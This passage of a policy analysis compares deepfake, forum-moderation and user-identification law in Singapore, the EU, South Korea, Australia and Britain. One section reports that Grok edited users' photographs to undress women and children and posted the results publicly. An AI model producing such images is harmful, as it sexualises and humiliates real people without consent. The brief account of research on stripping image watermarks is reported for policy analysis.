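South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users so in advance and to label its output. If people could mistake generated sound, images or video for reality, the label must be clear enough for them to recognise. Artistic and creative works can carry a less intrusive label.

The penalties are light. A company that fails to give the advance notice, or that ignores an order to correct a breach, faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none is likely before late January 2027. Like Article 50, the Act places duties on businesses but not on people who merely use their products.

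Unlike the amended AI Act, the Korean Act took effect without a list of banned systems. Australia also has no general ban on nudify tools in force, but eSafety has pursued the services through compulsory industry standards that require AI providers to guard against child sexual abuse material. In September 2025, eSafety formally warned a British company whose nudify sites had about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company withdrew from the country that November and was among the eight widely used services that eventually left or tightened their rules.

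The Australian approach, backed by the threat of penalties in the tens of millions of dollars, produced results earlier than the EU's. But its legal basis was the protection of children, so a service that reliably rejected photographs of children would have been in a much stronger legal position, even if it still made fake nude images of adult women.

### The Grok images in four systems

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in public replies to alter other people's photographs. Grok edited the photographs to undress women or put them in bikinis and posted the results under the original posts, and some of the pictures showed children.

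Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this number by extrapolating from a sample of about 11 days' output, counting sexualised images that appeared to show children. Some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, but even a quarter of that number in 11 days would be a serious failure.

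X restricted the image function to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Several governments were pressing the company by then, so no single regulator can be credited with these changes.

On 8 January the European Commission told X to keep its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January, roughly four weeks after the images began to spread, it opened a formal investigation under the DSA's duty to assess and reduce risks. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because the chatbot is either part of the platform or a system related to it.

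Her reading is persuasive because Grok posted its pictures directly on X. As of 3 December, more than ten months after opening the case, the Commission had not ruled. If this investigation takes two years, like the one that led to the €120 million fine, a decision will come in early 2028.

Vergnolle also doubts that the EU needed a new ban when it could have enforced its existing rules. She has a point about Grok, since the DSA already applied, but her argument is weaker for the ten nudify sites, which the DSA does not cover. The new ban may not speed up a future Grok case much. According to the preamble, examining AI inside a very large platform starts with the platform's DSA risk assessment, which means starting with the same reports that omitted Grok. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards.

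On 14 January, South Korea's media regulator, the KMCC, asked X for a plan to protect minors from sexual images made with Grok, relying on the youth protection duties that large services have under the Network Act. The privacy regulator began a preliminary inquiry later that month. South Korea's strongest tool was its criminal law on making sexual deepfakes. Whether that law covered a fake picture of someone in a bikini would depend on whether the picture could arouse "sexual desire or shame", the test in Article 14-2.

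Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sought information from X and xAI and could act on complaints about intimate images. In early January, it said that the images of children people had reported so far did not meet its threshold for child sexual exploitation material. This shows that much of the output fell just short of legal definitions written for nudity and sexual acts.

Singapore's OSC opened almost six months after the episode. At the time, IMDA, the media regulator, could already make a social media service hide sexual images of children from users in Singapore. Adults had no equivalent protection and could only use X's own reporting form, go to the police or sue. Today, a woman could report a nude image of herself directly to the OSC, but a picture of her in a bikini would probably count only as harassment.

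Indonesia and Malaysia, two of Singapore's neighbours, blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January and lifted the blocks within about three weeks, after X promised further safeguards. They got a commitment from X before the Commission reached a decision, but their users lost the whole chatbot in the meantime, and it is easier for a company to make a promise than to contest a finding.

### What labels cannot do

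A label would not have protected the women in the Grok images. Grok posted the images from its own account, so everyone who saw them knew that AI had made them, and the women were still humiliated. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, made a similar point when she announced the nudify ban, saying that being transparent about such content is "not nearly enough". In Singapore, a prominent label can even take a fake outside the legal definition of a deepfake.

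Labels are more useful against deception, but only if the mark survives attempts to remove it. In a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, the winning team removed about 95% of the invisible watermarks from a set of test images with little visible damage. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, an attack that works without access to the detector or knowledge of how the watermark was made. They tested it on seven watermarking methods, and even the most resistant watermark was detectable in only 43% of images after the attack. Newer watermarks may be more resistant, but attackers also have better image models now.

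Even when a mark survives, viewers may not see it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video containing standard origin data to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was not real. Article 50 requires the company that makes the generator to mark its output, but it does not require a small forum to read or show the mark.

Most of these tests work only if someone has added a mark. That can't be taken for granted with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The AI Act's marking duty applies to developers of open-source image systems, but users can delete the code that adds the mark. In the original release of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, that meant removing a single line.

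The nudify ban has the same difficulty. The preamble requires only that developers respond to misuse with measures that are reasonable for the way they released the system, and a developer cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. When someone runs such a model at home and posts the result on an anonymous board, no provider monitors the requests, and a private user has no duty to label the picture. The authorities would have to find the poster or get the board to act.

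## Anonymous users and the people who run forums

The victim of a deepfake posted anonymously on a forum can either pursue the person who runs the forum or try to identify the poster. Under Singapore's OSRAA, victims can sue the administrators of groups and forums, and the Commissioner of Online Safety can collect users' names and pass them on. The EU's highest court has required one kind of website to check who is posting before it publishes certain material. South Korea once required almost everyone to prove their identity before posting on large sites, until its Constitutional Court struck the rule down.

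### Who counts as an administrator

The bill in the Singapore Government Gazette defines an administrator as anyone who develops and maintains an online location, manages or supervises its use, controls its membership, or has authority to decide what material appears there. Pay and job title are irrelevant. A volunteer who can delete posts in a neighbourhood chat group is therefore an administrator, as is the person who created the group.

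The company whose service hosts a group is usually not the group's administrator. In the bill's illustration, A provides a social media service and B keeps a page on it. A could delete anything on B's page, but only because the page runs on A's service, so B alone is the administrator. The illustrations do not cover an independent message board whose owner also runs the software. That owner is probably both administrator and service provider, like a company that keeps a page on its own service.

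Administrators do not count as communicating other people's posts merely because they run the place where the posts appear. A victim cannot sue them as if they had made the deepfake, but can sue them under two torts (civil wrongs) written for administrators.

### Spaces set up for abuse

Section 90 applies to an administrator who runs a space in a way that facilitates or permits online harm, and who intends the harm or knows that it is likely. In *Second Reading Speech of the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill 2025*, Tong (2025) gave the example of SG Nasi Lemak, a Telegram group whose members shared sexual images of women.

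The court can consider the purpose of the space, its regular users, what they post, how common the harm is and how the administrator moderates. In one of the bill's illustrations, a chat group invites members to share intimate images of women and makes them confirm that the women agreed. The confirmation does not protect the administrator, who can tell from the members and the pictures that some of the women probably did not agree.

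In another illustration, users of a job advertisement website begin to sell intimate images taken without consent. An administrator who knows about this and does nothing has permitted the abuse, even though the site was lawful at first, but one who removes the advertisements within an hour, bans the sellers and warns other users has not permitted it. The hour is only an example, but few people who run a site in their spare time could act that quickly.

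A victim can sue under section 90 without contacting the administrator first. The Ministry of Law's *How do I take legal action against an administrator?* still recommends sending a written request to stop the harm, because the court can award additional damages if the administrator ignores the request.

### What a volunteer does with a notice

Most people who run forums do not intend harm, so section 91 will matter more to them. It applies once a victim sends an online harm notice on the official form. The administrator must then take reasonable care to assess whether the harm occurred and, if it did, take reasonable steps to address it within a reasonable time. Volunteer administrators have no fixed deadline, unlike twelve large services, which must meet deadlines of 6 to 48 hours.

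Suppose the nudified photograph of the colleague from the earlier example turns up in a hikers' chat group in Singapore. If the moderator receives her notice on Friday evening and deletes the picture on Saturday morning, that would probably be enough. The Ministry of Law's *Duties of administrators* suggests that if the same member posts it again, the moderator may also need to suspend the member's account.

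If the moderator leaves the picture up for longer than is reasonable, the court presumes that they failed to take reasonable steps unless the moderator proves otherwise. They have a defence if, through no fault of their own, they never received the notice.

Harassment is harder to judge than the nude image. If a landlord sends a notice about an "insulting" post on a tenants' forum, the volunteer moderator has to decide whether the post is abuse or a fair complaint, with no power to collect evidence. Deleting the post removes the risk of a claim by the landlord, and the Act gives the tenant no matching claim against the moderator, so volunteers will tend to delete posts when in doubt.

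Elysa Chen, a member of Parliament, raised this danger in the debate. Tong replied that some extra caution was "not a bad thing", though he said he did not want people to censor themselves. His answer is more convincing for Meta, which can pay lawyers to tell a harsh review from harassment, than for someone who moderates a forum after work.

The main safeguard is section 92, which lets an administrator sue anyone who sends a frivolous notice or knowingly sends a materially false one. This may discourage some bad notices, but a volunteer who has spent an evening dealing with one has little to gain from a lawsuit.

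The bill allows minimum damages in claims against administrators as well as posters, so a volunteer moderator who ignored a notice might owe at least S$5,000 for each intimate image.

Britain gives some idea of how small forums react to legal risk. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Act 2023 Repeal* records a parliamentary debate on repealing the UK's Online Safety Act, in which a speaker said that 300 small forums had reportedly closed or moved to larger platforms such as Facebook when the Act came into force. The number is second-hand. British forums also have to assess risks in advance, whereas a Singapore moderator can usually wait for a notice, so Singapore should lose fewer forums. A hobby group could still decide to close if its moderator reads about the S$5,000 minimum.

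Both torts cover only the five harms that the OSC can act on, so a moderator who receives a notice about a realistic but non-sexual deepfake has no duty under them until the government brings section 16 into force. To help with such cases, the 2025 bill also amends the Protection from Harassment Act so that the subject of a false statement can ask a court to make an administrator stop publishing it or attach a correction. The order is against the administrator, so the victim would not need to know who posted the video. The government can bring each of these amendments into force on a different date.

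### The Russmedia judgment

In August 2018, someone posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classifieds site owned by Russmedia Digital. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it.

A moderator in Singapore who acted that fast would almost certainly have met the duty to respond to a notice. In the Russmedia case, one Romanian court awarded the woman €7,000, another overturned the award, and a third asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance.

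On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice held under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning that the company helped decide why and how the data were used. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms let it copy, change and pass on what users posted.

The judgment requires the operator of such a marketplace to check, before an advertisement appears, whether it contains sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, health, religion or politics. If it does, the operator must also check before publication whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another legal exception applies. The operator must also take security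 measures against other sites copying such advertisements. It cannot avoid these duties by relying on the EU's protection for hosts that do not know about illegal material.

Data can be sensitive even if they are false, as in this case. A deepfake that shows a real woman offering sex would therefore need the same check. An advertiser cannot pass the check anonymously, so the judgment ends anonymous posting for this type of advertisement.

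The Court said that these duties were not general monitoring, which EU law forbids authorities to impose on hosts. That is hard to accept, because a site must examine every advertisement to find the sensitive ones. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had recommended the opposite result in February 2025.

Lawyers disagree over whether the judgment also applies to forums. The Court's formal answer refers only to operators of online marketplaces and to advertisements, and a gardening forum that earns nothing from its members' posts has a good argument that it does not publish them for its own purposes. But many forums carry advertising and have terms much like Russmedia's, and the definition of a controller does not depend on the type of site. In 2018 the same court held that the administrator of a Facebook page shared responsibility with Facebook for visitors' data.

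The narrow reading is better for ordinary discussion. People often mention other people's health, politics or sexuality in forum posts. If the judgment covered these posts, a forum would have to block a request for advice about a sister's depression until the sister had agreed. A court could avoid that result by using the parts of the GDPR that protect freedom of expression, but a forum owner cannot be sure of this in advance. The GDPR also has no exemption here for small operators, so a board that is exempt from most of the DSA because of its size could still face the heavier duty.

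In 2021 the High Court of Australia held that, in defamation law, media companies were publishers of the comments other people left on their Facebook pages, even if the companies did not know about the comments. New South Wales and other Australian jurisdictions have since introduced a defence for page owners who provide an accessible way to complain and take reasonable steps within seven days of a complaint. This defence brings their law closer to Singapore's system of notices.

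### How a victim gets a name in Singapore

Singapore's system for identifying users has three steps, each with its own section in the Act. These provisions have been in force since 29 June 2026.

The Commissioner can first use section 49 to demand information that any person or company already has, inside or outside Singapore. This can include login records, an email address or a telephone number. If the Commissioner is trying to identify a user, he must reasonably suspect that the user has conducted online harmful activity. He can also order a service to keep its records for a year.

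Section 52 goes further by letting the Commissioner order a service to collect information it does not have. According to MinLaw, he can give this order only to the same six services, including TikTok and HardwareZone, that he can order to hide identical copies of an image. They must take reasonable steps to identify the suspected user and tell the Commissioner what they did. These steps can include blocking the user from some or all functions until the user provides the information. Tong gave names, verified phone numbers and credit card information as examples, which the authorities can follow up with telephone companies or banks.

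A user can avoid this by giving up the account. Tong conceded that some users would do so and that the OSC would then be unable to identify them. The government rejected the alternative of making platforms collect everyone's identity in advance because most users never harm anyone.

Finally, under section 53, the Commissioner may give the user's name or contact details to the victim. LawPlayer's *Disclosure of end‑user identity information or contact details* shows that Parliament passed this section as worded in the bill. The victim, a parent or guardian of a victim under 18, or someone the victim has authorised can apply within 12 months of the harm or of learning about it, whichever is later.

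For now, victims can obtain an anonymous user's name only if they intend to sue or are considering it. Tong said the government intends to allow other purposes, such as self-protection. A woman who receives anonymous threats might want to know whether they come from a neighbour even if she never goes to court.

The Commissioner can attach conditions, such as a ban on publishing the name. An individual who breaks them faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. Andre Low, an opposition member of Parliament, asked whether a victim who publicly names a harasser to warn others could be guilty of doxxing (Low, in *Speech by Andre Low on Evidence, Fairness and Judicial Oversight*). Tong's answer to a similar question suggests they could, since he said that using a disclosed name to dox the perpetrator may be an offence.

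### Naming someone on suspicion

The Commissioner needs only reasonable suspicion to disclose a name. In *Speech by Eileen Chong on the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill*, Chong (2025) supported the power but called disclosure a "one-way door", because nobody can take back a name once the victim has it. Penalties for misuse apply only after the damage is done. Tong replied that posting something harmful is also a one-way door.

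Section 53 does not require the Commissioner to tell a user about an application for their name or to hear their side, even if the Commissioner suspects the wrong person. The Act's system of reconsideration and appeal covers directions and blocking orders, not the disclosure of a name, so a user can appeal to the panel if the OSC hides their comment but apparently not if it gives their name to a stranger. The user could ask a court to review the disclosure decision, but probably only after the stranger had the name.

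A better rule would be to notify the user and allow a few days for objections before disclosure, except where this would put the victim at risk. The delay would do the victim little harm, because the OSC can have the material hidden and the records preserved while it waits.

Section 55 of the bill also allows the Commissioner to pass on information for the investigation or prosecution of an offence under any written law. The OSC could therefore give police a user's name that it collected because of a harassment complaint, for use in an unrelated investigation.

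### When the service holds no name

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can also demand a user's identity or contact details from social media services, messaging services and websites. The Commissioner must believe on reasonable grounds that the service has the information and that it is relevant to the Online Safety Act 2021.

| Power | Who must answer | What it covers | Maximum penalty for a company |
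|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, section 49 | Any person or company | Information they already have | S$10,000 |
| Singapore, section 52 | Six named services | Information they must try to collect | S$500,000, plus S$50,000 a day after conviction |
| Australia, Online Safety Act 2021 | Social media services, messaging services and websites | Information they already have | A$165,000 at the 2025 rate |

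Australian victims have no equivalent of section 53, so they cannot apply to the regulator for a name in order to sue. They generally have to pay to seek a court order making the platform disclose it before they can start their case. A 2022 federal bill would have encouraged social media companies to identify people accused of defamation, but it lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for that year's election.

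Singapore's weak point is the S$10,000 maximum penalty in the first row. Telegram and Reddit are not among the six services, so the Commissioner can ask them only for information they already have, and refusing would cost them very little. The bill allows nationwide blocking of a service that disobeys a direction about harmful material, but not of one that refuses to identify a user.

Singapore's Ministry of Law says that a victim may apply for identity information "if available". A board that requires no account and keeps no logs can comply fully with section 49 by replying that it has no such information. The administrator may then be the only person the victim can sue.

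But the administrator may be anonymous too. Section 53 covers a user suspected of having "engaged in online harmful activity", and the bill's list of such activities does not include running a space where other people do them. An administrator who never posts a picture could argue that the Commissioner has no power to give their name to a victim, even though the victim has a right to sue them. The government could close this gap by extending section 53 to administrators suspected of breaching section 90.

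Renae Cheng, the content creator whose harasser posted AI-generated videos of her on TikTok, is in a better position because TikTok is one of the six services. The Commissioner could order TikTok to ask the harasser for identifying information. The harasser has already opened close to ten accounts and would probably abandon this one too, so the order would probably fail unless TikTok's existing records were enough to identify her.

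### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried identity verification, which Singapore rejected. From July 2007, the Network Act required large websites to verify users' identities, usually by resident registration number, before letting them post, though users could still appear under a nickname. In 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with at least 100,000 visitors a day.

Google refused to apply the rule to YouTube and instead switched off uploads and comments for users whose country setting was South Korea. Users could get around this by choosing another country. But Korean sites had to collect identity data, which made them attractive to hackers. In July 2011 attackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld.

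The evidence that the rule reduced abuse is mixed. The regulator's own figures showed that the share of malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the first year. Woo Jisuk and colleagues at Seoul National University compared posts on a Korean discussion board before and after the rule. They found in 2010 that participation fell sharply while the share of abusive posts changed little.

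Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti found a larger effect in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012). Swearing and similar behaviour fell by as much as 30% in some measures. The change came mainly from people who commented once or twice, while the heaviest commenters hardly changed. This makes the rule look poorly targeted, because a few persistent people can do much of the harm to a victim.

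On 23 August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name rule. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had fallen meaningfully. Users had moved to foreign sites, Korean companies were at a disadvantage, and people without a resident registration number, including many foreigners, found it hard to post. The court also held that the state could not treat all users as potential offenders when it could trace actual offenders afterwards.

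A separate rule, which survived for longer, required internet news sites to verify the identity of people who posted support for or opposition to a party or candidate during election campaigns. The court upheld it in 2010 and 2015, but struck it down by six votes to three on 28 January 2021. The majority was concerned that the rule discouraged anonymous political speech when it matters most.

South Korea still requires identity checks on message boards run by public bodies, a rule the court upheld by five votes to four in December 2022. People who want to stay anonymous can go elsewhere to complain about a ministry, so this rule restricts speech much less than the others did.

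The Korean experience supports Singapore's decision to identify only people suspected of harm. It also gives a reason to doubt how much anonymity contributes to abuse. When Tong introduced the Singapore bill, he named anonymity as one of three causes of online harm, alongside weak accountability and the profits that platforms make from sensational content. If anonymity were a strong cause, the 2007 rule should have had a clearer effect on the heaviest users, although many of them may not have believed that anyone would use the data to find them.

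### DC Inside and Ilbe

Anonymous boards remain a large part of Korean online life. DC Inside hosts thousands of boards, called galleries, where people can post without an account. The site shows the poster's nickname and part of their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Ilbe, a far-right forum, began as a collection of popular DC Inside posts.

The 2026 amendments to South Korea's Network Act require services with an average of at least 1 million daily users to handle complaints. DC Inside, one of the country's most visited websites, probably reaches that number, but the much smaller Ilbe probably does not. If so, someone who finds a fake video on DC Inside can use the complaints process that the amendments require. On Ilbe, the same person would have to rely on older rules, which let a victim ask a service to delete a post or block it for up to 30 days.

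The threshold reasonably spares small forums the costs, but a forum's size is a poor guide to how harmful it is. A fake can start on a small board and reach a large one within hours, and copies have already spread by the time the large one receives a complaint.

The fivefold damages are even less useful against ordinary users of these boards, because they apply to people who earn money from their posts and have a large following or many views. A person who posts on a gallery under a throwaway nickname usually neither earns money from the posts nor has many followers. The penalties for sexual deepfakes and defamation still apply, and police can often trace a Korean IP address through the telephone company unless the poster used a VPN.

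Volunteers run many of DC Inside's smaller galleries. South Korea's Network Act makes the company, not these volunteers, responsible for handling complaints. In Singapore, by contrast, a victim could send such a volunteer a notice and then sue.

### HardwareZone and the Singpass check

Singapore does not require real names on forums, but HardwareZone, its best-known local forum, has introduced a login that many users see as a step in that direction. To read posts classified as adults-only, users must prove that they are at least 18 through Singpass, the state's digital identity system. The Online Citizen's *HardwareZone’s Singpass age-verification move stirs privacy backlash amid broader online safety push* describes how the system works.

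HardwareZone introduced its age check to comply with IMDA's online safety code, after IMDA's 2024 assessment found the forum's earlier age barriers "easily bypassed". An AI model built by the forum classifies posts as they appear. The forum treats users who don't verify their age as minors and hides the posts the model flags from them, even if those posts break no forum rule.

HardwareZone says that it learns only whether the user is 18 or older. It gets the answer through sgID, a part of Singpass designed to share no more than necessary, and stores it with the user's profile. If this account is accurate, the check does not give the forum a name to hand over, and a demand under section 49 would produce no more information about a verified user than about an unverified one, except that they are an adult.

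Users were still worried. Singpass is tied to a person's national identity number, and some users compared the check to TraceTogether, Singapore's Covid-19 contact-tracing programme. Officials had assured the public about how they would use TraceTogether data, but it later emerged that police could access it for criminal investigations. Others feared that people would stop speaking frankly, or that the forum would tolerate only views that suit the establishment.

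TraceTogether is a fair reason for distrust, but it does not show that HardwareZone holds more information than it admits. Section 52 is a more concrete reason for concern. Since June 2026 the Commissioner has been able to order HardwareZone to collect identifying information about a suspected user, and the minister can prescribe which steps count as reasonable. A Singpass login that does reveal a name would be an obvious choice on a local forum. That would affect only suspects, but users cannot check how many there are unless the OSC publishes the number of notices it sends.

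In a poll on the forum, 303 of 489 respondents (62%) had said by 28 January 2026 that they had no intention of verifying, 181 had not verified but did not rule it out, and 86 had verified. These answers add up to more than 489, so some people chose more than one. The respondents also selected themselves, and people angry about the check had the most reason to vote.

The poll therefore shows strong opposition among active users, but it doesn't show that 62% of the forum's members will refuse. Adults who refuse also lose fairly little, because only the flagged posts are closed to them. One user predicted that the check would hasten the forum's decline but also said that the forum was already quieter than in earlier years. A fall in traffic after January would be weak evidence against the check unless it was clearly steeper than the earlier decline.

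## Forums and hosts outside the country

HardwareZone added its age check because IMDA regulates it and can fine its owner in Singapore. An anonymous board whose owner, staff and servers are all abroad can ignore IMDA. To act against such a board, a small state needs help from other companies or has to punish the users it can find at home.

| Measure | Who must cooperate | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
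| Order to the forum | The operator | The operator has nothing in the country to lose |
| Access blocking | Access providers in the country | The forum reappears at a new address |
| Removal from app stores | Mainly Apple and Google | The forum also works in a browser |
| Removal from search results | Search companies | Regular users already know the address |
| Withdrawal of hosting or security services | Companies abroad, often with no legal duty to help | The operator finds another supplier |
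| Withdrawal of payment services or advertising | Card companies, payment firms, advertisers | The forum needs little money |
| Penalty on a local user | Police and courts at home | Nobody can identify the user, or others carry on |

### 4chan and Ofcom

The fullest test of what happens when a foreign site refuses to comply comes from Britain, a much larger country than Singapore. Since April 2025 its communications regulator, Ofcom, has been trying to make the American board 4chan obey the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. 4chan lets people post without an account and deletes threads after a short time.

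Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, sampled the opening posts of 1,000 threads on the site's "Adult Requests" board and found that 86% asked for synthetic sexual images of someone without their consent. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

Ofcom's case concerns duties that cover the whole site, not these images in particular. According to the court opinion quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), Ofcom decided that the Act applied because 4chan advertised more than 20 million monthly visitors, over 7% of them British, or about 1.4 million people.

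On 14 April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risk from illegal content, and 4chan did not send it. In October Ofcom fined the company £20,000, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000, according to Curcio's *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (2026). Ofcom fined it a further £520,000 in March 2026. Of this, £450,000 was for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026). Ofcom's case record, *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), also lists new penalties totalling £800 a day, which end by 1 June at the latest and could add £48,000.

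When Ofcom again demanded payment, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

Few other companies have paid either. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, counts 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that. Two weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told another committee that four of the sites had geo-blocked the UK and three were running unchanged, according to *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026).

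The four geo-blocks would be more useful to a small state than the money. A site that blocks users in Singapore has fully complied with an OSC direction. But Griffiths points out that such a site can easily restore access, and Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site that is no longer in breach.

### The lawsuit in Washington

In August 2025, 4chan and the company behind Kiwi Farms, an American harassment forum, sued Ofcom in the United States. They argued that its demands violated constitutional rights, including free speech. They also objected that Ofcom had sent its notices by email instead of using the treaty between the United States and Britain, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*.

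Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. American courts cannot hear lawsuits against foreign governments and their agencies unless an exception applies, and he found that the exception for commercial activity does not cover regulating a website. He wrote that the forums wanted to use the courts "as a sword against Ofcom" and not as a shield.

The ruling helps Ofcom less than it seems to. Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom can collect its fines, but he noted that it would probably have to collect them in the United States, because the forums say they have no assets abroad. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge's remark that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties that are penal in nature. These remarks do not bind other judges, but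 a regulator would be unwise to ignore them.

As one would expect from 4chan's lawyer, Byrne treats the matter as a defeat for Ofcom. Dawes was more guarded, saying that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually have to give up collecting the fines.

Singapore would find it harder than Britain to enforce its fines in an American court, because fines for defying OSC orders follow a criminal conviction and the court could more easily call them penal. Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

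By 20 October 2026 Ofcom had not asked a court to block 4chan in Britain, although it can seek orders against access providers, payment firms and advertisers. Unpaid fines alone would not justify a block, but continuing breaches could, and Ofcom found that 4chan was still breaching its duties. Byrne wrote that his client had "already priced that in", which, if true, means 4chan is willing to accept the strongest penalty Britain has left.

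### The stabbing video on X

A company with a local business to protect may obey a country's order there but refuse to apply it elsewhere. On 15 April 2024 a teenager stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a livestreamed service at a church in Sydney. The next day eSafety ordered X to remove the video at 65 web addresses. X geo-blocked the posts in Australia, but eSafety argued that this was not enough because Australians could still reach them with a VPN.

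On 22 April the Federal Court temporarily ordered X to hide the posts from users everywhere. On 13 May Justice Geoffrey Kennett declined to extend the order. The Online Safety Act 2021 requires a company to take "all reasonable steps" to remove material, and it treats material as removed when nobody in Australia can reach it. A literal reading could mean that only worldwide deletion is enough, since some Australians will always use a VPN.

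Kennett held that this was not a reasonable step to demand. It would let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see, contrary to comity, the respect that legal systems owe each other. He also thought an American court was highly unlikely to enforce such an order. eSafety dropped the case in June.

The ruling concerned a temporary order over genuine footage of a newsworthy event. A nude deepfake of a private person is a better candidate for worldwide removal, because many countries already punish people who share one, so an order would conflict less with their laws. The EU's highest court has been more open to worldwide removal, finding in the 2019 Glawischnig-Piesczek case that EU law does not stop national courts from ordering it within the limits of international law.

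Singapore avoids the question because its directions stop at the border.

### Blocking as a last step and as a first step

Suppose the nudified photograph of the colleague appears on a board like 4chan. The bill printed by the Singapore Government Gazette classes access blocking and app removal as "orders following non-compliance", so the Commissioner can use them only after someone disobeys a direction. He can then, without going to court, order internet access providers to block the board. Providers will almost certainly comply, because ignoring the order is a separate offence. The Commissioner can also cancel a blocking order on his own initiative, for instance if the board later complies with the direction.

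This sequence suits a site where material stays up. On a board that deletes its threads, the photograph may be gone before the Commissioner can show that anyone disobeyed a direction. Copies can survive in archives that other people run, and each archive would need its own direction.

The OSC's figures for its first two months do not show whether it has ordered a block.

IMDA can act faster under an older power, section 16 of the Broadcasting Act 1994. On 22 October 2024 it used this power to order access providers to block ten websites (Digital Policy Alert, *Adopted IMDA order blocking inauthentic websites*). The sites posed as Singaporean, some with names close to those of real news outlets, and the authorities believed that foreign actors could use them for hostile information campaigns. IMDA (2026) announced another block of inauthentic sites on 23 April 2026.

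These blocks did not depend on a victim's complaint or on the publisher refusing an order. Singapore's POFMA blocks of news sites, by contrast, came after the publishers refused to publish a correction. Skipping the correction order makes sense for a site that hides who runs it, because its operator is unlikely to comply and may not answer. But nobody tests the authorities' judgment about who runs a site before they block it, and a mistaken block could hit a small genuine publisher.

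When a fake news site is blocked, its operator loses little more than a web address. Griffiths asks the British Parliament to make clear that courts can grant "dynamic orders", which Ofcom could extend to copies of a blocked site without a new hearing. IMDA does not need a court order, but it still has to find each copy.

No one seems to have published measurements of traffic to the sites Singapore has blocked, before or after the blocks, so it is unclear whether blocking cut off thousands of readers or almost none.

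The best evidence on access blocking comes from film and television piracy. Brett Danaher and colleagues, in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), compared the browsing records of a panel of British internet users, some of whom had relied heavily on the blocked sites and some of whom had not. When access providers blocked one dominant site in 2012, its users went to other pirate sites. After providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, piracy fell and visits to legal subscription services rose by roughly 7% to 12%.

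Blocking many sites at once therefore seems to work better than blocking them one by one. But the piracy results probably overstate what blocking would do to deepfake forums, because people who gave up piracy could pay for the same films elsewhere, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative.

### App stores and search engines

Removing a forum's app from app stores has little effect if people mostly read the forum in a browser. Removal matters more for services built around an app, such as Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed Parler from their stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, which kept it offline for more than a month.

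Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied the effect of Parler's closure in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (2023), using panels that recorded Americans' computer and phone activity. They compared Parler users with similar people who had not used it. On a given day, the closure made Parler users about 11 percentage points more likely to visit other fringe networks on a computer and 16 points more likely on a phone. Their total activity on fringe networks, including Parler, did not fall. Because the stores and the host acted within days of each other, the study cannot show what removing the app alone would have done.

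Search engines matter most to people who are not yet regular users. Before it closed, the deepfake site MrDeepfakes was the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, according to earlier research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro quote. Google said in July 2024 that ranking changes had cut exposure to explicit images by more than 70% in searches for deepfakes of named people. This is Google's own figure, and it doesn't count people who found the material outside its search results.

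Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets eSafety order a search engine to delete a link or an app store to remove an app, but only for the most serious class of material, such as child abuse images, and only after somebody has ignored a removal notice. A nude deepfake of an adult would not usually qualify.

### What happened when companies dropped Kiwi Farms

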